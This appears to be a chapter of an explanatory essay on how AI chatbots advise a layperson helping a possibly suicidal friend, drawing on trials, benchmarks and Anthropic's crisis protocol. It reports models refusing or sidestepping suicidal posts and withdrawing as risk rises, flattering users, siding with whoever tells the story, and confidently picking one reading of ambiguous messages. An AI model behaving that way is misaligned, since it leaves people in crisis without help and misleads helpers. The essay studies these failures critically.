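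Feedback is also much better in CPR. The helper can see the chest go down and come back up, and the dispatcher can hear the count. When Dan nods and says he's feeling better, he may mean it, or he may want Maya to leave. She knows him and may be able to tell which, but the AI isn't in the room, so it can't correct her the way a dispatcher corrects a caller who is pressing too slowly.

It's harder to judge how much harm Maya could do. A man whose heart has stopped will almost certainly die if nobody acts, so hardly anything a helper does can make things worse. Dan is alive and may well stay alive. If Maya recites lines that don't sound like her, he may feel that she is handling him and stop talking to the one person who came. But it's easy to exaggerate how fragile he is. In the 2025 survey of people who had received support, even phrases that the expert guidelines advise against were associated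 with slightly more reported benefit. Maya can usually correct a clumsy sentence, but a bad decision, such as leaving Dan alone with the pills because he seemed calmer, is hard to repair.

A checklist score would also mean less for suicidal crises than for CPR. A perfect score on a CPR checklist means that the instructions match a procedure with known effects on the body. Developers could already build a ChatCPR for suicidal crises, with the mental health first aid guidelines as its checklist, and it might well score 100%, but that would only mean that its advice matches what the expert panels voted for.

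Even good instructions can fail when someone tries to use them. The next section describes a randomised trial in which laypeople benefited much less from language models than one would expect from the models' own test scores.

Maya still needs more than general advice about being supportive. Much of what she has to do tonight is practical, and the AI can give her exact instructions for it, such as getting the neighbour to knock or calling an ambulance if Dan has taken something. It can also give her one plain question to ask him about suicide; the later section on the conversation covers the wording. After that, it should tell her that her aim is to find out how much danger he is in and keep him company while she does, and let her choose her own words.

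### How specific to be

The trade-off can be written down roughly. Let *p* be the chance that an exact instruction fits the situation and the helper carries it out properly. Let *B* be the benefit if it does and *H* the harm if it doesn't, and let *G* be the good that general advice would do instead. On average, the exact instruction is better when

*pB* − (1 − *p*)*H* > *G*.

If general advice would achieve nothing, this reduces to *p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*). If the harm from a wrong instruction is a fiftieth of the benefit from a right one, as may be roughly true of chest compressions, the instruction is worth giving even if it has only a 2% chance of being right. If harm and benefit are equal, it needs to be right more than half the time, and if the harm is four times the benefit, more than 80% of the time. Nobody can measure these quantities in a real emergency, so the numbers only illustrate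 how much the harm from a wrong instruction matters.

*G* depends on how soon professionals can take over. Handing over to them does a lot of good when a crew is two minutes away, but very little when it is forty minutes away on a mountain road. A doubtful instruction can therefore be reckless in a city centre but reasonable on a remote farm. An AI should ask where the helper is, or at least how long the ambulance will take, before deciding how much to leave to the crew. But if someone has stopped breathing, it shouldn't make the helper wait for these questions.

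The table applies this to situations Maya or another helper might meet.

| Situation | How reliable the procedure is | Cost of a wrong instruction | What the AI should give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult collapsed, not breathing normally | High | Low | Call on speaker, then exact compression steps |
| Suspected opioid overdose, naloxone spray to hand | High | Low, since naloxone does little to someone who hasn't taken opioids | Call an ambulance, then exact steps, including breaths if breathing stops |
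| Strong smell of gas | High | Low for leaving, high for tinkering with the supply | An exact order to get out, and no repairs |
| Dan has swallowed unknown pills | Depends on the drug | High, for instance if she makes him vomit | Exact steps for getting help and keeping the packets, with treatment left to the professionals |
| Dan is holding a knife | Low | Very high | Keep away and call for help, with no advice on disarming him |
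| Dan is awake and willing to talk | Moderate at best | Mixed | One direct question, the aim of the conversation, and the signs that should make her call someone |

An AI can give exact advice on getting help even when the right treatment is uncertain. "Call an ambulance, tell them he has taken pills, and read them the label" is as specific as any CPR instruction, and it gets professionals involved. The AI doesn't always have to choose between giving specific advice and referring the helper to professionals, because a helper often needs specific advice to get professional help quickly.

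An AI can be honest about not knowing what is wrong and still give clear instructions. For example, it could say, "I can't tell whether his heart has stopped, but if he isn't breathing normally, start pressing on his chest." A disclaimer needs to be no longer than the first clause of that sentence, and it should appear where it affects the decision, because at the top of the answer it only delays the first instruction.

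An AI should generally give exact steps when the procedure is well established, a mistake would do little damage, and serious harm is likely before professional help arrives. When the procedure is doubtful or a mistake could be fatal, it should give exact steps only for getting help and staying safe, and leave treatment instructions to the person who answers the emergency call. When the helper is talking with the person in crisis, the AI should give the helper a first sentence and a purpose for the conversation, and explain which signs mean it is time to stop talking and call for help.

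## When a helper's confidence outruns their skill

Even with good advice, Maya may arrive at Dan's door surer of herself than she should be. Overconfidence is hard to notice because it feels like being well prepared.

*Confidence* is how likely someone thinks they are to be right, and *competence* is how often they are right. *Calibration* is how well the two match. Suppose Maya makes ten judgements about Dan tonight and feels 90% sure of each. If nine turn out right, she is well calibrated, and if only six do, she is overconfident. The same applies to an AI that gives a confidence level with its answers.

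Knowing the limits of her skill can help Maya protect Dan. If she knows she can't tell a drunk man from one who has taken an overdose, she will ring someone who can. Dan is in more danger if she wrongly thinks she can tell the difference.

Maya may overrate her own skill and decide after a good talk that Dan is safe to leave alone. The AI may sound more certain than the evidence allows, for instance by telling her that "done" just means he is exhausted. A fluent answer can make both mistakes worse, because it reads equally well whether it is well grounded or a guess, and understanding advice feels a lot like being able to follow it.

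*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice's essay used to show the writer's inexperience, but with AI help a novice can now produce expert-looking work without the skill behind it. If the AI drafts Maya's text to Dan, it may sound as though a counsellor wrote it, but she will be on her own when he answers the door. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) notes that people usually check their thinking when something feels difficult, and that an instant, fluent answer takes that feeling away.

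### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a model's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten written cases, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants imagined they were the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

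The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three used a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the cases directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
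| Model names one in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. There was no detectable difference between the groups in choosing the level of care, and about 43% of all those answers were right. People in every group tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

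Some participants never gave the model all the information it needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of this information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which left the model little room to suggest anything else.

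The models also made mistakes. Two participants described symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

Participants also missed relevant conditions that the models suggested. The number who named one was at most about half the number who had seen one on the screen. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Participants weren't good at picking out the best suggestion. One justified a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

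For a helper, the level of care matters more than the name of the condition. Maya can call an ambulance without knowing what Dan has taken. The models working alone chose the right level of care only 56% of the time, so even perfect communication would have left many participants with the wrong answer. Newer models probably do better alone, and Bean and colleagues expect so too, but they think it is unclear whether people who use them will also do better.

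Maya's position is harder than the participants' in one respect. They had a full written case and still left things out, while she has only a two-line message from a man who has stopped replying. But she has much more reason to read the answer carefully, since the participants were paid £2.25 and the illness was imaginary. The trial didn't test people under stress or people asking for somebody else, so it can't show which difference matters more.

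### Whether AI makes people overrate themselves

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, gave people 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test and then asked how many they thought they had solved. In the second of two experiments, 245 people worked with ChatGPT and 207 without it. The researchers offered a bonus for an accurate guess.

People who used ChatGPT solved 13.3 problems on average and thought they had solved 17.1. Those without it solved 9.7 and thought they had solved 13.6. Using the AI raised actual scores by 3.6 points and estimated scores by 3.5, so people overestimated themselves by nearly four points either way. This result is less alarming than Aalto University's headline, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The first experiment found more overestimation with AI, but the comparison group for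 its 246 participants came from another team's earlier study.

Participants were also almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones, which is more worrying for someone who has to act on the advice. In the first experiment, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, averaging 82 when they were right and 77 when they were wrong. When a right answer and a wrong answer from the same person were compared at random, the right one had the higher rating only about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Participants with more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more.

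In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people to see how they respond to bad advice from an AI. Participants took an adapted version of a test whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. The paper calls adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny "cognitive surrender". According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*, accuracy fell to about 31% when the chatbot was wrong. Having a chatbot raised people's confidence even when its answers were wrong. People who trusted technology more were more likely to follow bad advice, and people who enjoy hard thinking were more likely to reject it.

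Other results suggest that AI doesn't always make people overconfident. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants underestimated their upcoming final test scores by an average of between half a point and one point, with no significant difference between the groups with AI and the group without it. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, cites research in which AI tools reduced people's general overconfidence but sometimes made them judge their own performance less precisely.

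People have trouble noticing which of an AI's answers are wrong. That is better established than the idea that using an AI makes them more overconfident, which is still unproven. Missing a wrong answer should worry Maya more, because she may get only one try. First aid training similarly raises confidence more reliably than it improves the help people give. The AI experiments used puzzles with known answers, whereas nobody will tell Maya what she got wrong in her conversation with Dan.

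### When the AI decides what "done" means

Maya might first ask what Dan meant. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied how models answer such questions. They wrote 24 prompts about dating, teachers, bosses and friends, each describing ambiguous behaviour. One was about a supervisor who had been unusually cold in two meetings, though nothing explicit had happened. They gave each prompt to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash in March 2025.

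Only 9 of the 72 answers left open what had happened. To count, an answer had to acknowledge the uncertainty, avoid settling on one explanation, and give no advice that made sense only under one explanation. In 29 answers the model decided what had happened, and 63 answers gave advice that assumed one explanation. For example, when a friend hadn't repaid a debt, Gemini said it leaned towards one explanation and then recommended a gentle, direct conversation, which treated the debt as an awkward misunderstanding.

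Cautious wording didn't prevent this. In 63 answers, the model used words like "maybe" or "possibly" but still relied on a single interpretation. Claude did this most often. For example, it told a student who worried about a teacher's low opinion that they were "probably reading too much into it". If Maya got a similar answer about Dan, she might go to bed instead of helping him.

Models also went along with the user's view more often when prompts were written in the first person (36% of answers) than in the third person (19%). So if Maya writes that Dan is always dramatic, an assistant may well agree with her, even though all it knows about him is what she has told it.

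The study was small. One researcher coded all the answers, none of the prompts was about a crisis, and all three models now have successors. The standard was also strict, and some of the advice that failed it may have been sensible for an unpaid debt or a cold supervisor. The study is a useful warning about a habit that would be dangerous in Maya's case, but the 87.5% failure rate is not an estimate of how current assistants handle suicidal messages.

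The study's standard also suggests that an AI can give firm advice without pretending to know what Dan meant, by looking for steps that make sense on every plausible reading of his message. Ringing him now is right whether he meant he was done with his job or with being alive, and at worst the call will be awkward. Leaving him to cool off until morning is right only if he meant the job. Until Maya knows more, the AI should recommend ringing him now and say plainly that the message could mean either thing.

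### What the safety tests measure

Developers can easily test whether a model knows the right answer. Bean and colleagues checked whether scores on such tests predict how well people do with the model's help. They picked 236 medical licensing exam questions that matched their ten cases. In several instances, a model scored above 80% on the questions matched to a case, while the people using it scored below 20% on the case itself.

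The researchers also replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient, which is a common way to test chatbots cheaply. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and case, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their success at naming conditions didn't predict at all which cases real people would find hard.

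This matters for suicide prevention because the main tests in that field also rely on simulated users or isolated messages. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health. One AI plays a user, following one of 100 profiles with different levels of suicide risk, and talks to the chatbot being tested. A second AI then answers up to 35 questions about the conversation to rate whether the chatbot noticed possible risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, talked supportively and was open about the limits of AI.

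The ratings seem reliable. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 conversations with an earlier version. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they agreed with one another at 0.77, and the AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. But the clinicians had mixed views on how realistic the simulated users were.

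In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) drew 2,046 messages from public mental health datasets and had an AI sort them into six kinds of crisis, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm and panic, or into "no crisis". Five models answered each message, and an AI judge scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Several models were generally reliable when someone disclosed a crisis openly, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly, and Dan's message is that kind of sign.

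Neither test scores advice to a worried third party. In VERA-MH, the ratings depend on whether the user shows signs of being at risk. Maya shows none, so a judge would probably mark her conversation "not relevant" and leave it out of the results, or might count the chatbot's concern as a false alarm. The categories in *Between Help and Harm* also describe the user's own state. A strict judge would put Maya's message under "no crisis", where full marks require the chatbot to answer "without overreacting or assuming crisis". A chatbot could therefore lose marks for urging Maya to get someone to Dan's door, even though that is the best advice it could give her.

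Broader health benchmarks may include some questions from worried friends and relatives. But a good score on either of these two isn't evidence that a chatbot would help Maya. Even a version with simulated Mayas would leave out using the answer, the step where the trial participants lost most.

### Too many caveats

Warnings can also backfire. Suppose the AI opens by telling Maya that neither of them is a professional, that the wrong words could make things worse, and that she should leave this to the experts. Each statement is defensible, but together they may persuade her to stay at home when she is the only person who knows that Dan is in trouble.

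A chatbot's caution can turn into withdrawal when people disclose their own suicidal thoughts. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) asked 43 therapists and trainees to play fictional clients talking to the open model OLMo-2-32b. The clients revealed one risk factor at a time, such as hopelessness or an earlier suicide attempt. As the risk factors added up, the model became less likely to invite the clients to keep talking, which is the opposite of what clinicians recommend.

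*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on social media posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Most models almost always engaged, but the worst, Phi-4-mini, refused or sidestepped between 21% and 28% of posts. Telling the models only that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them engage more but did not reliably make their answers safer. Refusals and risky answers both fell when the models received a protocol, written with clinicians' help, for acknowledging the person, checking on their safety and connecting them to support.

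An AI judge scored the answers in that experiment, and no real person acted on them. Still, the experiment suggests that a model can be both careful and useful. The models did best with specific instructions, and the same may be true of Maya.

An AI also has little reason to raise or lower her confidence as a whole, because she is good at some parts of tonight's job and bad at others. She can knock on a door, sit with a friend and ring a number as well as any professional, and she may well be better at getting Dan to open up. But she can't tell by looking at him how much he has taken, or promise that he will be safe by himself tomorrow. The AI should be encouraging about what she can do and blunt about what she can't. It could tell her, "You can sit with him without any training, but you need help to decide whether he can be left alone."

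### Keeping confidence in line

The table lists ways to keep a helper's confidence close to their ability, and whether the studies in this section tested them.

| Method | What it could look like for Maya | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Give one task at a time | "Ring the neighbour now, then write back." | No |
| Ask the helper to say the plan back | "What will you do if he doesn't open the door?" | No |
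| Name the sign that means stop and call | "If he says he has taken something, stop talking and call an ambulance." | No |
| State what is unknown | "I can't tell whether he has taken anything. Find that out first." | Something close to it, in a laboratory task; it improved decisions |
| Reward accurate self-assessment | Not practical in a crisis | Yes; people still overrated themselves by nearly four points in 20 |
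| Give feedback on the user's own judgement | A prompt to reconsider how sure she is | Yes; no clear effect on calibration |

The best evidence supports stating what is unknown. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes an experiment in which 110 people made decisions with an AI's advice. In four of the five groups, the AI was right 66% of the time, and the researchers varied how well its stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. People were 67% accurate when the confidence was uninformative and 78% accurate when it was almost perfectly informative. In the fifth group, the AI was right only 55% of the time but its confidence was equally informative, and people were again 78% accurate.

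Each group had fewer than 25 people, and no real chatbot can identify its own mistakes that well. But the experiment helps explain why a standard disclaimer does so little. A warning that appears on every answer can't help Maya work out which parts to doubt. The AI would be more useful if it were definite about calling an ambulance if Dan has taken pills and openly unsure about what "done" means. Yuan and colleagues similarly suggest separating what the user has reported from what the model infers, though they haven't tested whether this helps.

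Dispatchers coach CPR by giving one task at a time, which should make people less likely to choose badly from a list. A chatbot also loses marks under the VERA-MH rubric for giving resources in an overwhelming way, though that criterion is based on clinicians' judgement, not on an experiment with helpers. But Maya can't keep checking her phone once she sets off, so the AI should give her one thing to do immediately and then, before she leaves, the two or three steps she will need at the flat.

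Asking Maya to say the plan back would catch the kind of failure that was common in the Oxford-led trial, where people had the right answer on the screen and didn't use it. Doctors and nurses do this with patients and call it teach-back. The question has to be concrete, because almost everyone answers yes to "Is that clear?" If Maya replies that she will wait outside until Dan calms down, the AI can correct her while there is still time. But a good reply shows only that she has understood the plan, and she may still freeze at the door. If someone isn't breathing, the AI should skip the question.

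Naming a stop sign helps because people judge their own performance badly. Maya only has to notice that Dan has mentioned pills, not decide whether she is handling the conversation well. She may conclude that he is safe because he hasn't mentioned any, so the AI should add that the absence of the sign doesn't mean he is safe.

Researchers could test these methods without waiting for a real emergency. Volunteers would use a chatbot to prepare for a visit to a friend in crisis, played by an actor. Half would get ordinary answers and half would get answers that use the methods. Each volunteer would predict how well the visit would go, and clinicians who didn't know which answers the volunteer had received would score it. Comparing predictions with scores would show whether the methods made volunteers' predictions more accurate, and the scores alone would show whether they improved the help.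 Researchers would also need to count the volunteers who decided not to visit, since a method that made helpers more realistic by scaring them off would be no use to Dan.

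## Judging danger from one person's account

Suppose Maya types this at 11 p.m.: "My friend Dan basically says he's done with everything and now he's ignoring me. I'm scared he'll do something. What do I say when I get there?" Much of this is Maya's interpretation. Dan sent a text with the word "done" in it and hasn't answered since. Maya added "with everything" and assumed he is ignoring her.

A helper's account of someone else's crisis mixes what the helper saw or received with what they infer from it, and it leaves things out. Frightened people seldom separate observation from inference, and an AI can't do so without asking. Four questions would clear up most of these problems.

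| Question | What Maya's message gave | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|---|
| What exactly did he write, and what came just before it? | A paraphrase | "I'm done. Thanks for putting up with me" is much more worrying than "I'm done, night" |
| When did you last hear from him, and does he usually reply at this hour? | "Ignoring me" | Ten minutes of silence means little, but six hours from someone who always replies means more |
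| Has he ever tried to kill himself? | Nothing | An earlier attempt makes an ambiguous message more worrying |
| Who is with him, or could get to him quickly? | Nothing | A flatmate could look in on him now |

Maya may not know whether Dan has attempted suicide before. Crisis line callers often can't answer such questions either (Gould et al.). The AI should treat "I don't know" as unknown, not as "no", because people often hide attempts from their friends.

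The AI's questions mustn't delay her. It should first tell her to ring Dan, and ask the questions only if he doesn't pick up. It should also ask her to copy and paste his text, since people who retype a message from memory tend to tidy the wording. The last few messages are enough, because Dan hasn't agreed to share any of them and two years of his private messages won't help anyone decide what to do tonight.

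### Why the exact words matter

Bayes' rule shows how much a message should change an estimate of danger. The odds that someone is in danger after a message arrives equal the odds beforehand, multiplied by how many times more likely a person in danger is to send that message than a person who isn't. The numbers below are only illustrative, because nobody has measured them for texts like Dan's.

Suppose 1 in 100 people in Dan's position is in danger on a given night, so the odds that he is in danger are 1 to 99. If someone in danger is 20 times as likely to send his text as someone who isn't, the odds become 20 to 99, which is a probability of 20/119, or about 17%.

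If the AI has only Maya's summary, "He says he's done," the evidence is weaker, because those words could describe many texts that people send after a bad day at work. The summary is perhaps only 5 times as likely if Dan is in danger as if he isn't. The odds become 5 to 99, which is a probability of 5/104, or about 5%. Dan's state is the same in both calculations, and the estimate fell by more than two thirds because Maya paraphrased his text.

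The exact words can also lower the estimate. If Dan wrote "I'm done, going to bed", and people in danger are half as likely as others to send that, the probability falls to about 0.5%. Asking for the text therefore makes the estimate depend more on what Dan wrote and less on Maya's paraphrase, without pushing the AI towards alarm.

Dan's history matters as much as his wording. If an earlier attempt raises the starting risk to 5 in 100, the same two calculations give about 51% with the actual text and 21% with the summary. But the AI can't simply multiply again for each new worrying detail. A man who is angry with Maya might both send a curt text and stop replying, so his silence raises the estimate less than it would if the two were unrelated.

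Telling Maya that the risk is 17% would be a mistake. The figure would sound like a measurement, and she might relax because it is well under half. Even a 5% risk is plenty of reason to ring someone. The next section covers the harder question of how likely the danger has to be before she calls the police or an ambulance.

### Whose side the model takes

Asking good questions won't help much if the model then favours whoever is typing. Klem and Peters (2026) tested this in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, using 1,000 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave each model one version told by the person whom Reddit users had cleared and another told by the opponent. The model had to say whether the teller was at fault, without explaining. The table shows how often each model cleared both tellers.

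| Model | In the consumer app | Through the interface for developers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |

Maya would be using an app, so the first column is the one that applies to her. Researchers mostly test models through the developer interface, where three of the four looked more even-handed than in their apps. Klem and Peters couldn't determine why. The percentages may overstate the problem a little, because the models had no way to answer that neither person had done anything wrong. A model that reached that judgment would have cleared both people without contradicting itself.

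Newer models look better on a related test. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, compared a model's verdict on a user's own story with its verdict on a neutral retelling in the third person. A score of 0.5 means the change made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model judged the teller more leniently when the teller was the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, and the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56. The gap was easier to find in 2025. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) reports that seven models all deferred more to an opinion stated in the first person than to the same opinion in the third person, by 13.6% on average.

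That is progress, but it doesn't solve Maya's problem, because a neutral retelling of her message still contains only what she mentioned. A model could score a perfect 0.5 and still be wrong about Dan because she forgot to say that they had quarrelled on Sunday.

Telling a model to be kinder can also bring the bias back. Isley and colleagues told two models to be more receptive, which meant showing that they understood the user's view even where they disagreed. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini's from 0.49 to 0.54, so both began to favour the user. When the models wrote their answer first and then reworded it to be more receptive, the scores stayed at 0.48 and 0.50. An assistant talking to a frightened friend should probably also decide what the evidence supports before it thinks about how to say it gently. The gentle wording is worth adding because, in an experiment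 with 200 people, participants thought that someone in the wrong would be more likely to listen to the receptive versions.

Telling a model to disregard who is asking doesn't seem to work. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model. In the race and gender experiments, asking GPT-4.1 to answer as if it didn't know those details more than doubled the distance between its answers and the ones it gave when it didn't know them. Letting the model consult a fresh copy of itself that had never seen the biasing information did work, both for race and gender and for users' opinions, though the model sometimes overruled the copy in the user's favour.

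A developer could use the same method for Maya. One copy would be given only Dan's messages, and another would also be given her comment that he is always dramatic. Her comment is evidence, so the first copy's answer shouldn't simply replace the second's. But if the two answers differ sharply, the assistant's judgement rests on Maya's opinion of Dan, and it can ask her what that opinion is based on.

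Flattery causes another problem when the conversation is about somebody else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compares a sycophantic and a non-sycophantic model in conversations about a conflict. The sycophantic model mentioned the other person less and was much less likely to prompt the user to consider that person's point of view, which is the one that matters most for a helper.

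### Helping without relying on the account

An assistant that can't check a user's story can still help without relying on it. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) had a model write 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. Both replies do what the user asked, but only one relies on the user's word. In some of the conversations, the consequences fall on someone else, such as a neighbour the user wants to complain about. In one example, a user wants a reference letter that praises a young man's honesty with a garden project's money. The trusting reply vouches for his integrity, while the distrustful one offers a letter about his gardening skills and his experience of managing the money, without mentioning his honesty.

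The team could make six open models rely more or less on users' claims by adjusting the models' internal activations. Lowering trust also made the models less likely to carry out harmful requests, but lowering it too far made some of them worse at harmless ones. That is a reason not to build a suspicious assistant for people in a hurry. The experiments don't show how much ordinary assistants trust their users, and none of the scenario outlines involves a suicidal crisis.

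The distinction still helps with Dan. Ringing him makes sense whatever his text meant, but telling his employer he's suicidal is right only if Maya has read him correctly, and could do him lasting damage if she hasn't. The AI should ask for better evidence before it recommends a step that depends on her reading.

People in Dan's position have few other protections. Chen and colleagues identified 118 risks that arise when an assistant built for one user involves other people. Researchers had built or tested safeguards for only 32 of them and hadn't proposed any for 16. Existing consent measures mostly deal with cameras and microphones, for example by cropping bystanders out of a video, so they don't protect a man whose friend pastes in his texts.

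But it would help to follow one of the review's proposals, which is to keep each piece of information attached to the person it concerns and preserve any doubt about it. If an assistant with memory stores "suicidal crisis" in Maya's profile, it may later treat her as the one at risk. If it stores "Dan is suicidal", it has recorded her guess as a fact. At most it should remember that she was worried about a friend that night.

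### When the "friend" is the user

Some people who ask about a suicidal friend are asking about themselves, perhaps to see how the AI reacts before they admit it. The AI usually can't tell. Accusing Maya of hiding something would insult her and waste her time, but if the AI never considers the possibility, a suicidal user gets only advice about visiting someone else.

One reply can serve both the user who is worried about a friend and the user who is really describing themselves. It gives the practical steps for the friend first, then adds something like, "How are you doing yourself tonight? If any of this is about you, you can tell me." It also gives the number of a crisis line. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that helplines also advise people who are worried about someone else, so the same number works for either user, and neither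 has to explain which one they are.

Judging the danger is harder when the user asks for details. "How many of these pills would be dangerous for my friend?" could come from someone holding a friend's empty packet or from someone choosing a dose. A number would be most useful to the person choosing a dose. Someone helping a friend should call an ambulance or a poison line at once, whatever the number is, so the AI can leave it out and still give them everything they need.

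Developers test for disguised or indirect distress, but it is difficult to get right. Anthropic says users' intentions in conversations about suicide and self-harm are often ambiguous, and its single-message tests include indirect expressions of distress. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages with a clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1. Anthropic has since released newer models, and the figures don't separate out users who said they were asking for a friend.

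### When the worried partner is the danger

A different user might write, "My girlfriend's suicidal. She's left and blocked me. How do I find out where she's staying, and what do I tell the police so the hospital keeps her in?" All of this may be true, and he may be desperate to save her life, but he may also be the person she was trying to escape.

The AI should send him to people who can check on her without him. It can give him the emergency number and a crisis line, and suggest that someone she trusts try to reach her. It should not help him trace her phone, work out her address from photographs, or pick the words most likely to get her detained. The people he is sent to may well find her faster than he could, and he learns nothing about where she is if his concern isn't sincere.

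This reply carries a risk, because he could use a false report to send police to her door or put her in hospital against her will. The AI can limit that risk by helping him report only what he saw or received, with times. The person taking the call can ask about and check "She texted me at 9.40 that she can't go on", but "She's unstable and a danger to herself" gives them only his verdict. He should also tell them that she has left him and blocked him, since this may change how they respond. A sycophantic assistant could do harm by turning an abuser's story into calm clinical prose that sounds like a professional assessment.

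The AI should be more careful if the user rejects every suggestion that somebody else check on the woman he says he wants to help, or seems to care more about her address than about whether she is alive. Neither proves that he is lying, since frightened people can be controlling and single-minded too. But the AI doesn't have to decide whether he is lying, or accuse him of it, because its reply would be the same either way.

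The rule can delay honest helpers. If Dan had moved without telling Maya, the AI shouldn't search for his new address either, even though the lost time might matter. That seems the right trade-off, because Maya can ask the police to find him, but if the AI helps a man find an ex-partner who is hiding from him, the disclosure can't be undone. The AI can still help Maya with nearly everything else, including working out who might have the address and be willing to go.

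### When a sincere helper mistakes anger for danger

Maya might paste the whole text, which might read, "I'm done. Stop checking up on me." She and Dan had argued on Sunday, but she was too frightened to think that relevant and hadn't mentioned it. Dan may just be furious with her. If so, he won't welcome a midnight visit from her, and especially not from the police.

But anger doesn't rule out danger. Someone who is thinking of suicide may push people away, and an argument with a close friend can make a bad week worse. If the AI says that Dan is only angry, it replaces one guess with another. Yuan and colleagues saw models do this with everyday puzzles such as a cold teacher or an unpaid debt. The models replaced the teller's reading with a different, equally confident one in 8% of answers to first-person accounts and 17% of answers to third-person ones.

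The AI should suggest that Maya ask someone he isn't angry with to contact him. His sister could ring, or the neighbour could knock. This makes sense whether he is in danger or furious with Maya, because either of them could reach him sooner than she could, and a call from his sister is unlikely to make him angrier. The AI should also ask whether he has ever been violent, because that affects whether Maya should go at all. If nobody else can reach him and she has no reason to fear him, she should still go. An unwelcome visit might mean they don't speak for a few weeks, but that matters much less than reaching him if he is in danger.

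The AI can say all this without making her feel foolish. She was right to take the text seriously, and Sunday's argument makes it harder to interpret.

### Anthropic's protocol and its crisis banner

Few companies spell out what their systems do when someone asks on another person's behalf. Anthropic partly does in its published protocol on suicide and self-harm. Automated systems scan conversations in its consumer app for moments when crisis resources might help. According to the protocol, these include times "when a user seeks guidance on helping a third party in distress", as Maya does. Anthropic's Transparency Hub still pointed readers to the protocol in July 2026.

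According to the next part of the protocol, which covers what happens after detection, the app shows a banner with crisis services when a user may be expressing their own thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or is engaging with fiction or media on those themes. Neither situation includes someone asking how to help a friend. Anthropic's blog post on user wellbeing gives similar examples, of possible suicidal thoughts and fictional scenarios, and doesn't mention helpers.

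Anthropic describes the banner more broadly on its help page, saying it may appear when a conversation touches on topics that may be related to distress, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. That would cover Maya's conversation, so she may well see one. The protocol most likely omits helpers because of loose drafting rather than a decision to exclude them, but the documents don't make this clear. Anthropic could fix this by adding one item to the protocol's list.

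If a banner does appear, only part of it would suit her. The helpline is useful because she can call about Dan. The banner may also offer a safety plan, a short personal list of warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact, but Dan would have to write that himself, preferably on a calmer day. The app chooses helplines by the user's location. That works when Dan lives twenty minutes away, but it could give the wrong number to someone whose friend is in another country.

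Once the banner has appeared, it does not appear again for about two hours. Maya might dismiss it at 11 p.m. because she is only asking for advice, then write again from Dan's hallway at 12:30 a.m. and not see it. Claude can also give crisis resources in its own replies, which is better for a helper because Claude can explain whom the number is for, ask which country Dan is in, and repeat the number when she needs it.

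## Calling emergency services without the person's consent

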